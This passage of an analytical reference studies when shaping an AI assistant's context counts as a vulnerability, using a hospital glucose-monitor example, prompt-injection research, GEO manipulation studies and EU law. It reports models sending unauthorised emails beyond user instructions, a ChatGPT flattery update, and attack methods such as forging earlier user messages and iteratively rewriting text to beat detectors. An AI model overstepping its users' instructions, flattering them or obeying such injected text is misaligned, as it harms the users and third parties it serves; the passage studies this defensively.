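It also examines one agent acting for one user, so it would not detect an assistant that recommended A to nearly every clinician if each recommendation was defensible on its own. Siu and colleagues recognise a related gap, in which harmless actions combine to do damage. In their example, an agent copies a sensitive file into a folder and later opens that folder to everyone.

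The evidence on existing defences has the same limit. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks planted in the material that agents read, a defence that restricts which tools an agent may use cut successful attacks by 88%. Defences that mark outside text or repeat the user's request cut them by 28% at most. Siu and colleagues cite these results as support for checking whether actions serve the task. But an assistant doesn't need an unusual tool to recommend the wrong monitor, so restricting its tools would not help the hospital.

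The framework is even weaker when the interested party runs the system. Siu and colleagues define direct prompt injection as a user's request that conflicts with the developer's instructions. Under this definition, as under OWASP's 2026 definition, a clinician who asked the assistant to ignore its supplier's preference for A would be the one committing the violation.

### Appropriate flows of information

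*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) takes its definition from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, passing on information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. For example, it is appropriate to send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer would be wrong even if the sender meant well.

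Five parameters describe a flow of information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian adapt them to an agent that is deciding whether to act:

- the sender is whoever made the request;
- the receiver is whoever gets the result of the agent's action;
- the subject is the person whose data or interests are at stake;
- the information type is the kind of data or action involved;
- the transmission principle is the authority for the action, which for an agent usually means what its user has agreed to.

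One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The important question is whether the approval is real, and that question concerns the transmission principle. Looking for a hidden command would not help, because the email doesn't contain one. A defence that ignored everything in outside emails would also ignore genuine approvals.

An agent that gets all five parameters right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate. To do that, it has to consider whether the action serves the user's interests and protects other people's.

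### The paired emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested existing defences with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by only one clause. One email claimed an authority that the user had never given, for instance that company policy had already cleared the user's AI assistant to send confirmations. The other had a neutral clause, such as one saying that an automated reply would be fine.

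They first gave the emails to two of Meta's programs for detecting prompt injection, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2. They scored each program by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen email with a false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, so neither reliably told the two kinds apart. This is unsurprising, because such programs learn to detect phrases like "ignore all instructions" and these emails had none.

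In the second test, an AI assistant with a tool for sending email read one message at a time. Its user had either asked only for a summary or asked it to send replies. The researchers compared Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, with SecAlign, a version of it trained further to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| Model | User wanted a summary: neutral email | User wanted a summary: false claim | User wanted replies: neutral email | User wanted replies: false claim |
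|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The correct figure in the summary columns is zero. Llama sent an unwanted email about half the time, and SecAlign, the safety-trained model, did so much more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have taught it to resist only certain wording patterns. The training may also have clashed with the system prompt, which allowed the assistant to act when appropriate.

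The false claims raised the rate of unwanted emails by only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Most of the failures would have happened with a polite, truthful message from a colleague, so the experiment is better evidence that these models overstep their users' instructions than that false claims of authority mislead them. It covers only one model and its safety-trained version, and a language model wrote the emails.

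SecAlign resisted attacks of a more conventional kind, but reported fewer of them than Llama did. Both models received about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, and were told to summarise the emails and report anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email. Llama reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

### Violations with nobody attacking

An information flow violates contextual integrity if it breaks the norm for its context, whoever caused it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mostly write about an adversary who manipulates the context, but two of their experiments have no adversary.

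In one scenario, a colleague forwarded a message from outside the company and asked the user's assistant to do two things. The user had authorised the first, such as updating a project tracker, but not the second, which was to write to the outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 such cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

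The colleague in these cases did not lie. The models treated permission for one request as permission for the other because both arrived together. The hospital's problem is similar because the specialist's permission to add documents has, in effect, become permission to decide what the assistant recommends.

The other experiment tested whether experience with proper requests makes models less likely to carry out improper ones. A user allowed someone to make a certain kind of request, and that person then asked for something the permission didn't cover. With no earlier requests to go by, three models complied in about 30% to 36% of 300 cases. After a history of proper requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4.

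Malice still affects how much can go wrong. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the attacker and the assistant. The attacker rewrote the emails repeatedly and got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. A sincere colleague would not do that, so a definition based only on effects can cover both the attacker and the colleague even though they pose very different risks.

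### Can any fixed rule get every case right?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can stop every bad flow without also stopping some good ones. Suppose an agent has only the email about the travel refund. If it always accepts claims of approval, it will pay when the approval is invented, and if it always rejects them, it will refuse people whose approval is real. Judging whether the request is legitimate doesn't solve the problem, because someone can also invent the reasons for it. An email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday, which would justify a quick reply if it were true.

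The paper's appendix makes the argument precise using two situations that look identical to the agent, where acting is right in the first and wrong in the second. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of wrongly acting in the second situation is p, and its chance of wrongly refusing in the first is 1 − p. These add up to 1 whatever rule the agent follows, so at least one is 50% or more.

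The proof is correct, but it assumes that two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the proof does not show such situations exist in every deployment. An agent that can look up the refund in the company's approval system will see different records in the two situations, and one that asks the department head will get different answers. But each check takes time and makes the agent less autonomous, and nobody can check everything.

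The theorem rules out a perfect policy for indistinguishable cases, but some policies are still better than others, and an organisation can choose which error it would rather make. If 99 in 100 refund claims are honest and the company can recover a mistaken payment, accepting them is sensible. If the request is to delete the only copy of a database, refusing is better even if most such requests are genuine.

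The formal statement requires that an attacker could have produced the second situation, but the proof relies only on the two situations looking the same. It therefore applies equally to an employee who sincerely misremembers getting approval.

It applies to the specialist too. A specialist who believed in A could write the same two pages whether A really is the best monitor for most of the hospital's patients or B is just as good for many of them. An assistant that had only those pages would have to give the same advice in both cases, and in one of them it would be wrong. Knowing whether the specialist was sincere would not help the assistant tell the cases apart, but prices and a list of compatible pumps would.

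Contextual integrity also covers a part of her case that the other definitions leave out. She is the original sender, the clinician is the receiver, and the patient is the subject. These roles are accurate when she writes her pages. But if the assistant leaves out her name, the clinician receives a recommendation that appears to come from the hospital. If the hospital's norm is that a paid consultant's advice arrives with the fee disclosed, this flow of information breaks the norm, even though she entered the fee in the register. The assistant would have caused the breach by separating the advice from its source.

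Counting the patient as the subject also matters, because the patient is not one of the assistant's principals. Siu and colleagues judge an action by the objective the user set, whereas under contextual integrity the hospital can also consider how the recommendation affects the person who will wear the device. By the same reasoning, the hospital could condemn a preference for A that the assistant's own supplier had put in the system prompt.

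The theory can't determine whether something is a violation when no norm exists. Even if the assistant named the specialist and mentioned her fee, the hospital would still have to decide how much one consultant's guidance should count. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take the norm as given in their theorem, and they acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about norms. Consultants to the makers of A, B and C might each propose a different norm.

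## When should context shaping count as a vulnerability?

The hospital can't wait until consultants for the makers of A, B and C agree on how much one doctor's guidance should count. It needs criteria that give the same result whichever company pays the author. Researchers and search companies have published tests for when a publisher's efforts to influence AI answers go too far, which is a closely related question.

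### Published tests for acceptable optimisation

In the 2026 survey of generative engine optimization (GEO), Martinez proposes four tests, and a rewritten page has to pass all of them:

- its facts and qualifications remain true;
- readers can verify its statistics, reviews and references;
- it informs the reader and contains no hidden commands to the model;
- it discloses the commercial interest behind it and does not invent criticism of competitors.

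None of the four depends on whether the author meant well. A marketer who makes up a testimonial fails even with good intentions, and a cynical marketer can pass by adding a verified source.

The diabetes specialist's guidance would pass the first three tests. It probably fails the fourth, because her fee is listed in the hospital's register but not on the pages themselves. If she added a line about the fee, the guidance would pass all four, but the assistant might still recommend monitor A as often as before. The tests apply to a text, so they can't detect a problem that comes from how heavily a system relies on that text.

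Wen and colleagues, in their position paper on GEO, draw a similar line. They think benign and malicious optimisers both want visibility, but benign ones use only true and verifiable content, while malicious ones also use fabricated statistics, fake endorsements and prompt injection. "Malicious" here describes a method more than a state of mind. They also acknowledge that commercial optimisation often works through accurate content that breaks no policy.

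In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) write that optimisation and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism". They cite Martinez for this, although Martinez's tests check only whether a commercial intent is disclosed, not whether it is good or bad. The paper's own experiment shows how hard this distinction is to apply. Li, Shao and colleagues rewrote ordinary web documents with seven GEO methods, kept the facts the same, and labelled every rewrite an attack, although no real publisher was involved whose intent they could have recorded.

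Their defence trained a ranking program to place the original documents above the rewrites, and gave the answering model written advice on using sources. It cut the average share of answers that relied on a rewritten document from 50.3% to 6.2%. It would presumably also demote an honest publisher's documents if they had been rewritten with the same tool.

A third approach is to look for persuasion. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model score product listings and web passages on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, signs of popularity, urgency, disparaging comparisons, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. They did not ask the model whether the claims were true. In one attack, a first-person account of trying several brands of engine hose moved the promoted hose from tenth place to first.

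The method caught 89.6% of one kind of attack and 96.2% of another, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. On web passages alone, the detection rates were only 50.0% and 77.1%. The method also misses text that succeeds without making an argument, so it may miss the specialist's pages, which mostly describe A at length.

In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani (2026) tested an even subtler kind of influence by adding an invented brand to one sentence of an informative article, with no instruction, recommendation or claim that the brand was better than others. A second copy of the article was identical except that it lacked the brand. When the questions closely matched the article, answers named the brand up to 62.7% of the time, although none of the questions mentioned it. Few content tests would flag that sentence, but comparing answers based on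 the two copies reveals its effect.

Google considers both purpose and observable facts when it judges manipulation of its search results. It bans "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", a rule it made explicit in May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Several of its rules depend on purpose, such as the rule against generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. But when Google's reviewers check whether a site is lending its reputation to outside content, they consider "objective factors", including whether the page names its author and the same text appears elsewhere.

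In its worked examples, Google says it would probably act against an anonymous article on a business site if the article links to a seller of CBD oils without disclosing that it is commercial. It would probably leave alone a named freelancer's cooking articles with clearly marked affiliate links. A reviewer could reach both decisions without knowing either writer's intent.

### Four conditions

The criteria below draw on these tests and on the older definitions that judge a violation by who influences what. They are this reference's own synthesis, not a standard, and nobody has tried them out on a working system. Context shaping reveals a vulnerability when all four conditions hold:

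1. **Effect.** The system's behaviour changes measurably against a neutral comparison.
2. **Authority.** The party had no authority over that behaviour, or exceeded the authority it had.
3. **Visibility.** The people the system serves could not see the influence, or would reject it if someone told them.
4. **Risk.** The change puts those people's interests, or a stated security property, at risk.

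The first condition needs a definition of "effect". Martinez writes the effect of changing a document as

τ = E[m(Y(T(d))) − m(Y(d))]

Here d is the original document, T(d) is the changed version, and Y is the answer the system gives after reading either one. The function m turns an answer into a number, for example 1 if it recommends monitor A and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over many runs. In a neutral comparison, the balanced text replaces d, so τ measures only the effect of the slant.

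The party needs authority over the behaviour that changed, even if it was entitled to take the action that changed it. One way to check is to ask whether the party could have obtained the same result by openly ordering it. The hospital's device committee could tell the assistant to prefer A, but the specialist could not. Outside companies almost never have authority over someone else's assistant, so the second condition rules out very few of them, and the other three conditions are needed to distinguish an ordinary web page from a problem.

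People can see an influence only if they can tell, while deciding, that an interested party has shaped the answer, and often they can't. When Salvi and colleagues told a bookselling assistant to promote certain titles, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. Blatant promotion is easier to spot. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) overwhelmingly recognised unsolicited suggestions of particular Amazon products as advertising. A clinician who asks for a recommendation and gets a reasonable one has far fewer signs of influence to notice.

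The second half of the visibility condition covers influence that people can see but can't avoid. If A's maker openly sponsored the assistant and the hospital required clinicians to use it, a label would not make the arrangement acceptable to a clinician who objected.

The fourth condition keeps harmless and helpful changes from counting as vulnerabilities. For example, someone might quietly add to the library a reminder that leads the assistant to check pump compatibility more often. Clinicians wouldn't see the influence, but it wouldn't harm anyone's interests. A stated security property is a rule that the operator has written down, such as "only the device committee may change which monitor the assistant prefers". With such a rule, the hospital can act on a breach before any patient gets the wrong device.

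The change doesn't have to benefit the party to count as a vulnerability. If the specialist's pages had made the assistant favour C, patients would face a similar risk and the assistant would have the same weakness. Her fee is still useful evidence. It suggests which documents to test first and which direction of change to expect, and a shift that matches her financial interest is harder to dismiss as a coincidence. But the assistant might also favour A because A is better, so the neutral comparison is still needed.

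### Measuring the specialist's effect

Suppose the hospital writes 500 questions about invented patients with different budgets, pumps and medical needs. It asks the assistant these questions under three conditions: when the library has no guidance on monitors, when it has neutral guidance, and when it has the specialist's pages. The neutral guidance is also two pages long and covers the same facts about A, but it gives B and C equal space and includes prices and pump compatibility.

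| Guidance in the library | Answers recommending A | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 of 500 | 34% |
| Neutral | 200 of 500 | 40% |
| The specialist's | 305 of 500 | 61% |

A's share rises by 27 points between the first row and the last. Balanced guidance accounts for 6 of those points, because accurate information about A makes it more attractive to some patients. The slant accounts for the remaining 21. Comparing her pages only with an empty library would have exaggerated that effect.

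The hospital also needs to know how much of the 21 points could be chance. For two independent sets of answers, the usual 95% interval is

0.21 ± 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 500 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 500) = 0.21 ± 0.061

The slant therefore adds between about 15 and 27 percentage points. Zero is well outside that range, so the first condition holds.

The formula assumes that all 500 answers in each condition are independent. Suppose the hospital had written only 50 patient descriptions for each condition and asked about each patient ten times. Answers about the same patient would resemble one another. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 11 to 31 points. This is why Martinez warns against treating repeated answers as independent.

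Martinez also recommends using three to five wordings of each question, repeating runs on different dates, randomizing the order of the documents, including a placebo text of similar length, and counting refusals and errors. Wording matters because small changes in a question can change what a system reads. Wen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of equivalent questions on seven OpenAI and Google models. On the Google models, the two questions in every pair led to different sets of cited websites.

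The authority condition is also met. The specialist could add documents, but the hospital never gave her the right to decide which monitor its assistant would favour. Her pages moved that decision by 21 points. If the device committee had asked her to set the policy, the condition would not be met, and anyone unhappy with the result would have to raise it with the committee.

The visibility condition gives the same result, because the clinician sees a recommendation that appears to come from the hospital, without the specialist's name or her fee. The hospital doesn't need to ask a sample of clinicians whether they would accept the influence, since they couldn't see it.

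To test the last condition, the hospital can check the answers against each invented patient's pump. Suppose that with neutral guidance, 4 of the 500 answers recommended A to someone whose pump doesn't work with it, and with the specialist's pages, 31 did. The pages would then clearly put patients' interests at risk. If the extra recommendations had all gone to patients for whom A worked as well as B at the same price, this condition would be much harder to meet.

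All four conditions hold in this example, so the hospital has a vulnerability. It is in the assistant, which gives one author's pages great weight and removes the author's name from the advice. To find out how general the weakness is, the hospital could add equally lopsided pages favouring B to a copy of the library. If B's share also jumps by about 20 points, deleting the specialist's pages won't be enough, because the next enthusiast's pages will have the same effect.

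### When the evidence favours monitor A

Now suppose a large independent trial finds that patients who wear A have far fewer dangerous drops in blood sugar. The hospital adds the trial to its neutral guidance, which still covers prices and pump compatibility, and the assistant recommends A in 60% of answers. With the specialist's pages, which now also report the trial, it recommends A in 61%.

The slant added one percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 7, so by this measure the first condition fails. The specialist still earns her fee, hopes for more recommendations of A, and sees the assistant recommend it as often as in the first example, but a balanced account of the evidence would now have produced nearly the same result.

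The hospital should check more than the average. Because her pages don't mention pumps, they could get the monitor recommended to the wrong patients even if A's overall share stayed the same. If unsuitable recommendations rose from 4 to 31 here too, the behaviour would have changed on a measure that matters, and the first condition would hold. It is therefore best to choose the measures before running the test and to include at least one that counts bad outcomes.

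### How severe is it?

A vulnerability that meets all four conditions can still be minor. Four questions help to rank it.

| Aspect | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The effect ends with the conversation | The text stays in memory, a library or a trained model |
| Reach | One user or one task | Everyone who asks about the subject, perhaps on several systems |
| Reversibility | Deleting the text restores the old behaviour, and people can undo their decisions | The behaviour outlasts the text, or people can't undo what they did |
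| Detectability | An ordinary user can see the influence in the answer | Only a comparison test reveals it |

The promotional buttons Microsoft found would rate high on persistence whenever an assistant saved their message. They could also reach many people, because the same method can target Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

Reversibility depends partly on what users can do themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding a short request to the user's prompt removed the effect of sponsored recommendations on all twelve models tested. Harmful sponsored products were the exception that mattered for policy, because educating users about them was not enough. Even with ordinary products, users have to suspect a problem before they think to add the request.

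The specialist's pages are persistent and hard to detect. They reach every clinician at one hospital who asks about monitors, which is serious but limited. Deleting them would restore the assistant's behaviour quickly, but some patients would already have an unsuitable device. Reporting the four ratings separately is better than adding them up, because a good score for reach could hide irreversible harm.

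### The other cases

The same conditions give mixed results for the cases that were hard to fit into the security frameworks. In the table, "yes" means that the condition for a vulnerability holds.

| Case | Measured effect | No authority, or exceeded | Hidden or unwelcome | Interests at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional buttons that write to memory | Not yet shown | Yes | Yes | Depends on the recommendation |
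| Accurate product page that states the main drawback | Little or none | Yes | Depends on the answer | Seldom |
| The May 2025 edit to Grok's instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's flattery update | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Freelancers' shared mark | Yes, in experiments | Yes | Yes, for employers | Yes, if the mark is no guide to skill |
| Hidden instructions to AI reviewers | Varies by model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
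| Essays meant to improve later models | Only for large synthetic collections | Yes | Usually | No, if the models do improve |

Grok was plainly bringing up South Africa in replies about baseball, so detecting it didn't take 500 queries. The effect of the buttons still needs to be measured properly. For the product page, the best evidence is the SafeGEO experiment, in which truthful rewrites that kept the main drawback made little difference. Whether the flattery update counts as a vulnerability depends on what counts as authority, which one of the main objections to these criteria also concerns.

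### Objections to judging by effects

All input changes behaviour, and an assistant that ignored its library would be useless, so a test based on behaviour change alone would count every helpful document as a vulnerability. Under these criteria, the neutral comparison removes the effect of giving the assistant relevant facts, and the other three conditions exclude changes that someone authorised, that people can see and accept, or that harm nobody.

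This answers most of the objection, but not how large an effect has to be to count. With 50,000 queries per condition, even a difference of less than one point would be statistically significant. No formula can determine what size of shift matters, so the hospital has to decide that beforehand.

No baseline is neutral, because whoever writes the balanced guidance decides which facts to include and in what order. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) makes this argument about politics, where a position that looks neutral to one group looks biased to another. But it concludes that approximating neutrality is still practical and worthwhile.

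In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to choose the most neutral answer. They survey people on both sides of an issue and score each side's average approval of an answer from 0 to 1. They discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap between the two scores.

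A study with 7,434 participants tested the idea on 20 disputed US issues, including abortion and gun control. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph were most often the most neutral. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. People approved of them less than of answers that took their own side, but the average drop was under 10%.

The hospital could ask clinicians who prefer A, B or C to rate several drafts of the neutral guidance, and use the draft that all three groups approve of most evenly. It would have to check the facts first, since people can agree on a text that leaves out something important. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, but the choice of a glucose monitor depends partly on facts.

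It could also use more than one baseline. Suppose a draft by admirers of A gives 46% and one by admirers of B gives 37%. The specialist's 61% is 15 or 24 points higher, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in both cases. The hospital can conclude that her pages have an effect without deciding which draft is fairer. When reasonable baselines give opposite results, it is unclear whether the first condition is met, and this may happen often in disputes over values.

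**The people served disagree.** Some clinicians might welcome a colleague's strong opinion, while others would want to know about the fee. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 64.6% called advertisements in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. What people say about commercial influence can also differ from what they do.

Salvi and colleagues observed a milder reaction. After learning which books the assistant had promoted, participants chose again between their book and $1 in cash. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, and most of those who had kept it the first time did so again. This is weak evidence that they would have agreed to the persuasion beforehand, because they had already chosen the book and may have grown attached to it.

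Disagreement matters more when everyone can see the influence and only some object than when the influence is hidden, because hidden influence meets the third condition whatever people would have said. When the influence is visible, an operator could let each user switch it off. But if a single policy has to cover everyone, somebody must decide how many objections are enough and whether a patient's objection counts for more than a clinician's, because the criteria don't settle either question.

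**Developers hold formal authority over their models.** A company that trains or runs a model can make it do almost anything, so the second condition might never apply to the parties with the most influence. The limits of that authority partly resolve this problem. A supplier that builds an assistant for the hospital has agreed to carry out the hospital's policy. If it adds a hidden preference for its own monitor, it exceeds its authority even though it controls the system prompt.

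Public promises can also limit a company's authority. OpenAI has said that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers, so a sponsored answer would exceed the authority users had reason to think the company claimed. The flattery update is a harder case because OpenAI was entitled to train its own model, and whether it went too far depends on what it had led users to expect.

If a shop that has promised nothing tells its own assistant to push its own books, the second condition is not met. The customers may be worse off than the patients in the hospital example, but under these criteria the shop's assistant has no vulnerability. Dropping the authority condition for developers would cover the shop, but it would also make every unpopular design decision a security flaw. This objection therefore remains partly unanswered, and it is the most serious gap in the criteria. Consumer law may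 be a better way to deal with such a shop.

**Small effects add up across many authors.** A thousand articles may change an answer even if each one has almost no effect. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network that appears to work this way. They paid a GEO firm to publish two articles about a fictitious company, then used the names of the firm's other clients to trace related accounts. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles.

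Each article looks ordinary, and on one platform the typical account has nine followers. The pattern appears only when someone compares the accounts, which post about the same client in the same weeks and copy one another's headlines, often within an hour. One bicycle brand appeared in 1,185 articles from 188 accounts. In a pilot test, the researchers asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in nine product categories. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages the assistants cited came from the network, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to it.

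An organised network can count as a single party, so the right comparison removes or neutralises all its articles at once instead of testing them one by one. Tang and colleagues could not do this on commercial assistants, so their results show exposure but not how much the network changed any answer. Across 14 clients, they found no significant link between how much the network had published about a client and how often assistants named it. They also note that their data identify "publishing behavior, not intent".

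Authors who act independently are harder to deal with. If 21 specialists who have never met each add honest guidance that raises A's share by one point, together they could have as much effect as the original specialist, yet each would pass the hospital's test. With 500 queries per condition, the hospital has about an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point effect. Detecting a one-point effect as reliably would take about 38,000 queries per condition.

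The hospital could still replace all 21 documents with neutral ones and measure the combined shift. That would reveal a weakness in the assistant, but the second condition refers to a party that exceeded its authority, and no one did so here. The specialists might be right about A, or they might all have learned about it from the same sales representative. The four conditions work for one author or an organised group, but they don't work well for many people who favour the same thing without coordinating.

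## What should still depend on intent?

Under the four conditions, the hospital's assistant has a vulnerability regardless of what the diabetes specialist intended. But the hospital still has to decide how thoroughly to test its repair, what to ask of the people who write for its library, and whether anyone deserves a penalty. It would be odd to treat the specialist and a saboteur alike in all three decisions.

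### The worst case and the average

A sincere contributor writes what seems right and goes back to work. An attacker looks for the text that does the most damage, and looks again after the hospital adds a defence. Let L(d, x) be the harm when text x reaches a system with defence d. The two risks are then

sincere contributors: E[L(d, x)], averaged over the texts such people are likely to write

attackers: max L(d, x), taken over every text an attacker could submit

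The attacker also chooses x after d is in place, so a defence that stopped every attack last year may stop few next year.

Suppose one in every 1,000 plausible pages of guidance would make the assistant recommend a monitor that doesn't work with the patient's pump. If staff add 200 pages a year, the chance that at least one does this is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. An attacker with a copy of the assistant can test pages in private. Even by guessing randomly, the attacker would have about a 95% chance of finding a harmful page within 3,000 tries, and would then submit only that page.

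The two risks need different tests. For sincere contributors, the hospital can sample ordinary pages. If 3,000 pages cause no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. That offers little reassurance about attackers, who need only one page that works. To test the defence against attackers, the hospital needs testers who know how it works and keep changing their approach. It should report how often these testers succeed within a given number of attempts.

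The difference can be very large, as it was when Claude Sonnet 4.6 could keep rewriting its emails until an assistant obeyed them. Filters have a similar problem, and Nimase and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken detection defences in other settings. They didn't tune any of their own ranking attacks against their detector, so its catch rates may be too optimistic for attackers who adapt. The rates are a better guide to how often it would catch text from a copywriter who doesn't know the filter exists.

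### Can well-meaning parties search as hard as attackers?

The obvious reply is that sincere people run tests too. A marketer might write many versions of a page, believe all of them, and keep the one that assistants recommend most. If the drafts have effects e₁ to eₙ, the effect to expect is

E[max(e₁, …, eₙ)]

With one draft, this is the ordinary average. As n grows, it approaches the effect of the most powerful text the marketer would be willing to publish. Suppose honest drafts raise monitor A's share by amounts that follow a bell curve, with a mean of 5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 6. The best of ten would raise it by about 14 points and the best of a hundred by about 20. The second figure is close to the 21-point slant in the hospital example, even though every draft is honest.

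Feedback makes a large difference in experiments. Nimase and colleagues had the same language model write promotional text in two ways. Writing it once, without feedback, moved items up by 5.3% of the greatest possible climb and took 7% of them to first place. Testing versions on the ranking model and building on the best ones raised those figures to 17.9% and 24%. The second method needed an average of only 74 runs of the ranking model per item.

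Firms that sell generative engine optimization already work this way by hand, querying the assistants again after publishing. Li and colleagues describe automated optimizers that learn an engine's preferences, which reduces the work. Competition could have the same result without anyone running a test if sellers copied the pages that did well. Training can also have this result inside a company, as happened with OpenAI's flattery update.

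But sincere people search a smaller set of texts, because they won't publish what they regard as dishonest. How much protection this gives depends on the harm. On GPT-4o-mini, Nimase and colleagues found no significant difference between the search with feedback and the best plain rewrite, which a model wrote in one attempt. An author can therefore tilt a recommendation nearly as far with ordinary promotional prose. Sincerity gives more protection against unauthorised emails, because the attacker's most common trick for getting an assistant to send one was to forge a message from the user, which a sincere person would consider dishonest.

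The adaptive-adversary argument is therefore strong for theft and sabotage but much weaker for slanted advice. For advice, the hospital could base its testing budget on how many drafts an author has the resources to test, which is a better guide than malice. A device maker with a marketing department warrants many more test attempts than a doctor who writes two pages in their spare time.

### Blame, deterrence and honest contributors

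In criminal law, "fair labelling" is the principle that the name of an offence should match the wrong committed. If the hospital recorded the specialist under the same heading as someone who stole patient data, the record would mislead anyone who later read her file, and the heading would be less useful for finding thieves.

Deterrence is poorly suited to sincere people, as the survey by Guo and colleagues suggested. Threatening the specialist with a penalty for "poisoning" would probably either have no effect on her or persuade her to stop writing guidance. If she stopped, clinicians could be left worse informed about A.

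Blanket suspicion can make software use fewer ordinary documents as well as fewer manipulated ones. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a fixed instruction to scrutinise possibly manipulated sources. The share of answers that relied on a rewritten document fell from 45.5% to 36.4%, but the model's use of ordinary documents, compared with a test that had no rewritten ones, also fell, from 89.7% to 71.7%. A ranking program trained specifically to demote the rewrites did far better on both measures, at 10.1% and 98.8%.

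A filter can also be unfair to particular groups of honest writers. When Nimase and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of untouched descriptions in four collections, it flagged 43% of those in a fifth, though that collection had only 30 items. A shop with a similar house style would have reason to complain, especially if the filter labelled it an "attacker".

### What European law requires

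Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans supplying or using AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

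The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interprets "purposefully" as a description of the technique, not a requirement of intent. A technique qualifies if it is designed, or "objectively" aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. The provider need not intend harm, and a system may have learned the technique without anyone intending it to. In one of the Commission's examples, a system learns to manipulate because manipulation scores well in training on human feedback. Intent to distort behaviour is sufficient for the ban to apply, but not necessary.

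The ban relies partly on foreseeability where other rules rely on intent. Regulators are to ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took such steps. Intent still matters when regulators set the fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, because one of the factors the Act lists is whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

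The ban applies only to providers and deployers of AI systems. If the hospital were in the EU, its supplier would be a provider and the hospital a deployer, but the specialist would be neither. A supplier that secretly told the assistant to prefer A might break the law if patients received devices that didn't work with their pumps, but probably would not if they only paid a little more. The threshold is high, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and transparent advertising remains lawful.

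The Commission's guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum reported in the same series that, a year later, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. We can still only guess how a court would treat a well-meaning supplier.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, leaving Article 5(1)(a) unchanged but banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A supplier is liable if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. A deployer is liable only for using the system for that purpose. This division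 of liability would also suit context shaping, because whoever builds a system can test its effects in advance, which an individual contributor usually can't do.

EU consumer law also looks mainly at effects. The European Commission explains that, under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities need to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The directive treats hidden promotion as a misleading omission if the trader fails to identify its "commercial intent", the context doesn't make that intent apparent, and the omission is likely to change the consumer's decision. "Commercial intent" here means that the message is meant to sell something. A bookshop could sincerely believe in its own titles and still break this rule if its assistant recommended them without disclosing the promotion.

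This covers part of the gap that the authority condition left for shops with their own assistants. It doesn't help the hospital much, because clinicians choosing devices for patients are not acting as consumers.

### What American computer-crime law requires

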